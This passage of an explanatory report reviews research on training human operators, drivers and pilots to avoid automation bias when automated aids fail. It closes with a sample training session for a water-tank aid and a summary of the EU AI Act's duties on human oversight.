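| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

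Practice with missed alarms made people look at the plant more often when the alarm was silent, and most of them caught the first fault the alarm missed. The group without this practice caught up after the alarm missed a single fault in the test, which suggests that one or two failures are enough to change how people monitor. The practice did not improve how people checked diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of each group followed the wrong one.

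Bahner and colleagues consider this separation desirable, because people should distrust only the function that has failed. But if one faulty sensor feeds both the alarm and the diagnosis, a missed alarm is also a reason to doubt the next diagnosis, and these trainees did not draw that conclusion.

A later experiment found the same pattern a week after training. Forty-five people practised for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. Those who had practised with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. They may have learned that the aid sometimes misses faults but that any diagnosis it gives is correct.

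Training has reduced automation bias but not eliminated it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Some people did follow wrong advice after every kind of training, but the conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect. Even Skitka's explanation of the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. Experiencing failures in training has helped only with the type of failure that trainees experienced, so an operator who has practised only with frozen gauges may be no better prepared for a wrong density value.

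### Warnings about the data in hand

Biros, George and Zmud (2002) tested warning people when they were about to use doubtful data, instead of weeks earlier in a classroom. Their field experiment involved professionals whose computer records someone else could have manipulated. Traditional training changed neither how much manipulated data the professionals detected nor how many false alarms they raised. Warnings about data quality improved detection, as did warnings combined with instruction at the moment of need, but the combination also led to more false alarms.

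Better detection was associated with more accurate work and more time on each problem, so the warning may have worked partly by making people spend longer on the data. False alarms were more common when work was less accurate. In signal detection terms, longer checking can raise sensitivity, but the added instruction also seems to have lowered people's threshold for calling data bad.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common bad readings are. Suppose that a warning with instruction raises the share of bad readings caught from 60% to 80%, and the share of good readings queried from 5% to 10%. If 1% of 1,000 readings are bad, people would catch two more bad readings and query about 50 more good ones. If 20% are bad, they would catch 40 more bad readings and query 40 more good ones. It therefore makes more sense to give the warning when something has gone wrong, such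 as frost at the tank, than to post it permanently.

The result may not carry over fully to sensors. A person who manipulates records has a motive, which hints at where to look for errors, but a frozen gauge has no motive. Someone must also know enough to issue a warning, and no one has reason to issue one when a sensor fails silently. The cyber-attack warnings in Gontar and colleagues' simulator study also show that a warning can draw attention away from useful instruments if it does not name the affected one.

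### Teaching drivers a system's limits

Car makers and safety groups have tried explanation on a large scale because most drivers get no other training in the systems that steer and brake for them. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, report two experiments, each with 60 people, on systems that included adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance.

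In the first experiment, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and when they do not work reliably. One group also answered questions and got feedback, and another learned about distraction and overtrust. The second experiment compared videos with instruction in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. All the trainees then drove in a simulator and faced situations the systems could not handle.

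Every kind of training improved people's knowledge. Feedback improved it most in the first experiment, and in-car lessons improved it more than videos in the second. But no kind significantly improved people's decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. In-car lessons may have helped in situations that closely resembled the lesson, but the evidence was inconclusive.

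Every participant in these experiments had some training before the simulator drive, so the results compare types of training and do not mean that training is useless. They show that a better score on a knowledge test is poor evidence of better decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019), in which information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

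Training can also leave people too confident. Work Truck describes a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which 90 people drove the same vehicle. Half heard that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities. The others heard that it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and the driver's responsibility. The first group was more confident afterward, sometimes more than the system's abilities justified. The groups differed in both the name and the training, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

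### Teaching drivers their responsibility

A list of a system's limits may be too long for drivers to remember. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared a video listing such limits with one about the driver's job. In the first version of the videos, the list covered 41 situations in which the systems may not work. The other video showed only two situations, each twice. The driver first crashes while looking at a phone, then watches the road and brakes or steers in time. Both videos lasted about eight minutes.

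DeGuzman tested revised versions on 40 drivers in a simulator. Thirteen saw the video on limits, 13 saw the one on responsibility and 14 saw neither. Every car had a monitor that displayed a warning when the driver had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. Drivers could earn a bonus partly by doing a search task on a screen beside the wheel, which gave them a reason to look away.

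Before any sign of trouble, the responsibility group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the search task than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 35% to 90% fewer), and 65% fewer than the group that learned the limits. The responsibility group also took control sooner than the limits group when a conflict developed. Training made no difference to whether drivers took control at all, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result on decisions.

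Part of the benefit appeared only in situations the videos had covered. Both videos mentioned cars changing lanes ahead, but neither mentioned very slow or suddenly braking vehicles. The responsibility group had 4.7 times the untrained group's odds of acting or getting ready early in the lane-change events, but no such advantage in the braking events. The published article, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), likewise reports added benefits for events the training covered.

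The two videos differed in format as well as message. One was mostly a list with pictures and the other told short stories that ended in a crash, so the storytelling may explain part of the difference in results. Drivers can also see the danger directly when they look up from a screen, which many operators cannot do. An operator whose display is fed by a frozen gauge sees the same false number no matter how often they look, so a lesson about responsibility has to include which independent instrument to check.

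### Unpredictable practice for pilots

Pilots' regular simulator checks follow standard scenarios, so crews often know what to expect. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested less predictable training with 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 runs in which an engine or the rudder failed.

Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same few runs in blocks. The experimenters at first told the other ten only that something would go wrong, and explained the right response after the first run of each pair. These pilots faced the failures in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds, and took longer to identify them during practice.

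Pilots with unpredictable practice did better in a new scenario that combined two problems. The right engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to see that slowing down would make the aircraft harder to keep straight. Those with unpredictable practice showed better understanding and used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018).

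In another test in the same experiment, the displayed airspeed fell a further knot behind the true airspeed every second, starting at lift-off. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the display with the nose angle, the rate of climb, the ground speed or the feel of the controls. The two groups did not differ significantly in this test.

Landman and colleagues did not expect a difference on this test, which they used to check that the groups were otherwise alike. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it provides no evidence that varied practice with engines and rudders makes pilots quicker to suspect an instrument. Varied practice helped them apply a principle they had learned to a new case. To catch false airspeeds, pilots probably need varied practice with them.

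### Drills and questions

An operator can also drill a fixed procedure until it takes little thought. *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, by Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, compared drill with two other training methods, again on a simulated life-support system but this time without a diagnostic aid. Forty students completed the study.

The drill group practised each of five faults five times, following written steps. A second group practised less often but switched its focus between keeping the system stable and finding the fault. A third group did the same, but its instructor sometimes froze the simulation to ask what state a reading was in, what that meant and what to do next.

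Drill worked better for the faults people had practised, and the frozen-simulation questions worked better for new ones. This pattern was statistically clear for the speed of diagnosis but reached only the 10% significance level for accuracy. Burkolter and colleagues expected the questions to improve people's awareness of the system's state, but the group that answered them scored no better on tests of it, so it is unclear why the questions helped.

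The faults, such as leaking valves and wrong controller settings, were in the plant, and the sensor readings were accurate. The study supports combining drill and questions to teach diagnosis in general, but it did not test whether either method helps people find a bad sensor.

### How long the effects last

Few experiments have run long enough to show whether the effects of training last. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, one early failure affected participants' checking for the whole two-hour session. An experiment with 45 people found effects on errors after a week, although differences in trust disappeared during the test.

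Burkolter and colleagues tested people immediately after training, two weeks later and six weeks later. Diagnosis was generally worst at two weeks and better again at six, which forgetting alone cannot explain. Each test used a different selection of faults and also gave people practice, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how quickly the skill decays.

In a separate online study, DeGuzman compared two kinds of training by showing people video clips of traffic before training, after it, and again four to nine weeks later. There were few differences between the two. The study recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from how they would drive. None of these experiments followed working operators for a year, although an operator may go several years without seeing a real fault. An employer will have to retest people to know whether its training has lasted.

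### A sample session for one aid

These results are enough to plan a training session, though nobody has tested the plan as a whole. The session uses the water tank from earlier, now 2.5 metres high, and an aid that reads the level gauge and recommends when to open or close the inlet.

Operators first trace the data path from each instrument to the advice. They find that the aid uses only the level gauge, and that the level and pressure gauges send data through the same interface card, while the flow meters use another.

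They then predict what the screen would show for each fault before seeing it. Suppose the water starts at 1.50 metres and the flow meters indicate a rise of 0.05 metres a minute. After ten minutes, the three sources should give these depths in metres.

| What has happened | Level gauge | Pressure gauge | Flow meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The level gauge has frozen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
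| The level gauge has lost its signal | Blank | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The shared card has stalled | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| The inflow meter reads too high | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| The tank is leaking | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The last three rows look identical. An operator who trusted the majority would believe the two gauges, and if the card had stalled, the tank would overflow ten minutes later. Writing out the table shows that operators cannot identify the fault from the screen and that somebody has to measure the depth by hand. A depth of 2.00 metres suggests a stalled card, and 1.50 metres suggests a faulty inflow meter or a leak.

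Trainees then complete 20 practice runs in mixed order, 12 normal and eight with faults. Two of the faults are obvious, such as a lost signal. The other six are silent and include both kinds of failure that the Berlin experiments separated. A frozen gauge stops the high-level alarm from sounding, and a gauge that drifts low makes the aid recommend opening the inlet further. The instructor does not say beforehand which runs contain faults, but gives the answer after each run.

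In some runs the instructor freezes the simulation and asks the operator which instrument could be wrong and which further measurement would confirm it. The operator also has to choose a fallback before the tank overflows. Closing the inlet is safe for all the faults in the table, so the operator can do that first and then look for the cause.

The instructor scores hits and false alarms separately. Suppose one operator queries seven of the eight faulty runs and six of the 12 normal ones, while another queries six faulty runs and one normal one. The first catches more faults, but if only 1% of readings at the plant are bad, about one in 58 of the first operator's queries would be right, compared with one in 12 of the second's. Querying that often is fine if the operator only has to glance at another gauge, but expensive if production has to stop. Scores from 20 runs are rough, so they are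 better for choosing what to practise next than for ranking people.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Trace the pipeline | Judgement. Explanations improve knowledge, but drivers did not make better decisions |
| Predict how each fault will look | Judgement. It may counter looking without seeing, but nobody has tested it here |
| Meet failures in practice | Evidence, from several experiments with students |
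| Include both silence and wrong advice | Evidence that practice with one does not protect against the other |
| Mix the faults and do not announce them | Evidence from one small experiment with pilots, on engine and rudder failures |
| Freeze the run and ask questions | Weak evidence, from plant faults with true readings |
| Choose a fallback before finding the cause | Judgement, supported by accidents in which crews recovered that way |
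| Score false alarms as well as misses | Theory, and the field experiment in which instruction increased both hits and false alarms |

Faults occur in 40% of the session's runs, and people who have just experienced a high error rate tend to expect that rate to continue. At the end, the instructor should therefore tell operators the plant's real fault rate and the conditions in which faults are more likely.

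A fair test needs a fault that the operators have not practised. The instructor could fill the simulated tank with brine without telling them, so that the pressure gauge shows 2.20 metres when the level gauge and the flow meters both show 2.00. If operators catch the frozen gauge but not the brine, they have learned to recognise particular faults but have not yet learned a way of checking. Repeating the test some weeks later with another new fault would show what they have retained. The interval is a matter of judgement, because the experiments provide no good basis for choosing it.

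### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

In the European Union, the competence of some operators is also a legal matter under the AI Act of 2024. The Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Aircraft and cars are mostly covered by their own safety laws instead. An alarm that follows only rules written by people generally does not count as an AI system.

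Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

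Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor how the system operates and, if it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital or water company that supplies its own sensor data therefore has duties concerning its data as well as its staff. Article 4 separately requires providers and users of AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy".

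The Act does not require a particular training method or set a minimum detection rate. Telling people about failures was among the weaker methods in the experiments, but an employer might still try to meet the duty on automation bias with a lecture. Records of how many unannounced faults each overseer caught and how many false alarms they raised would be much better evidence of competence than a signed attendance sheet.

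The EU AI Act's duty on AI literacy has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as water and electricity supply, start on 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so employers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.
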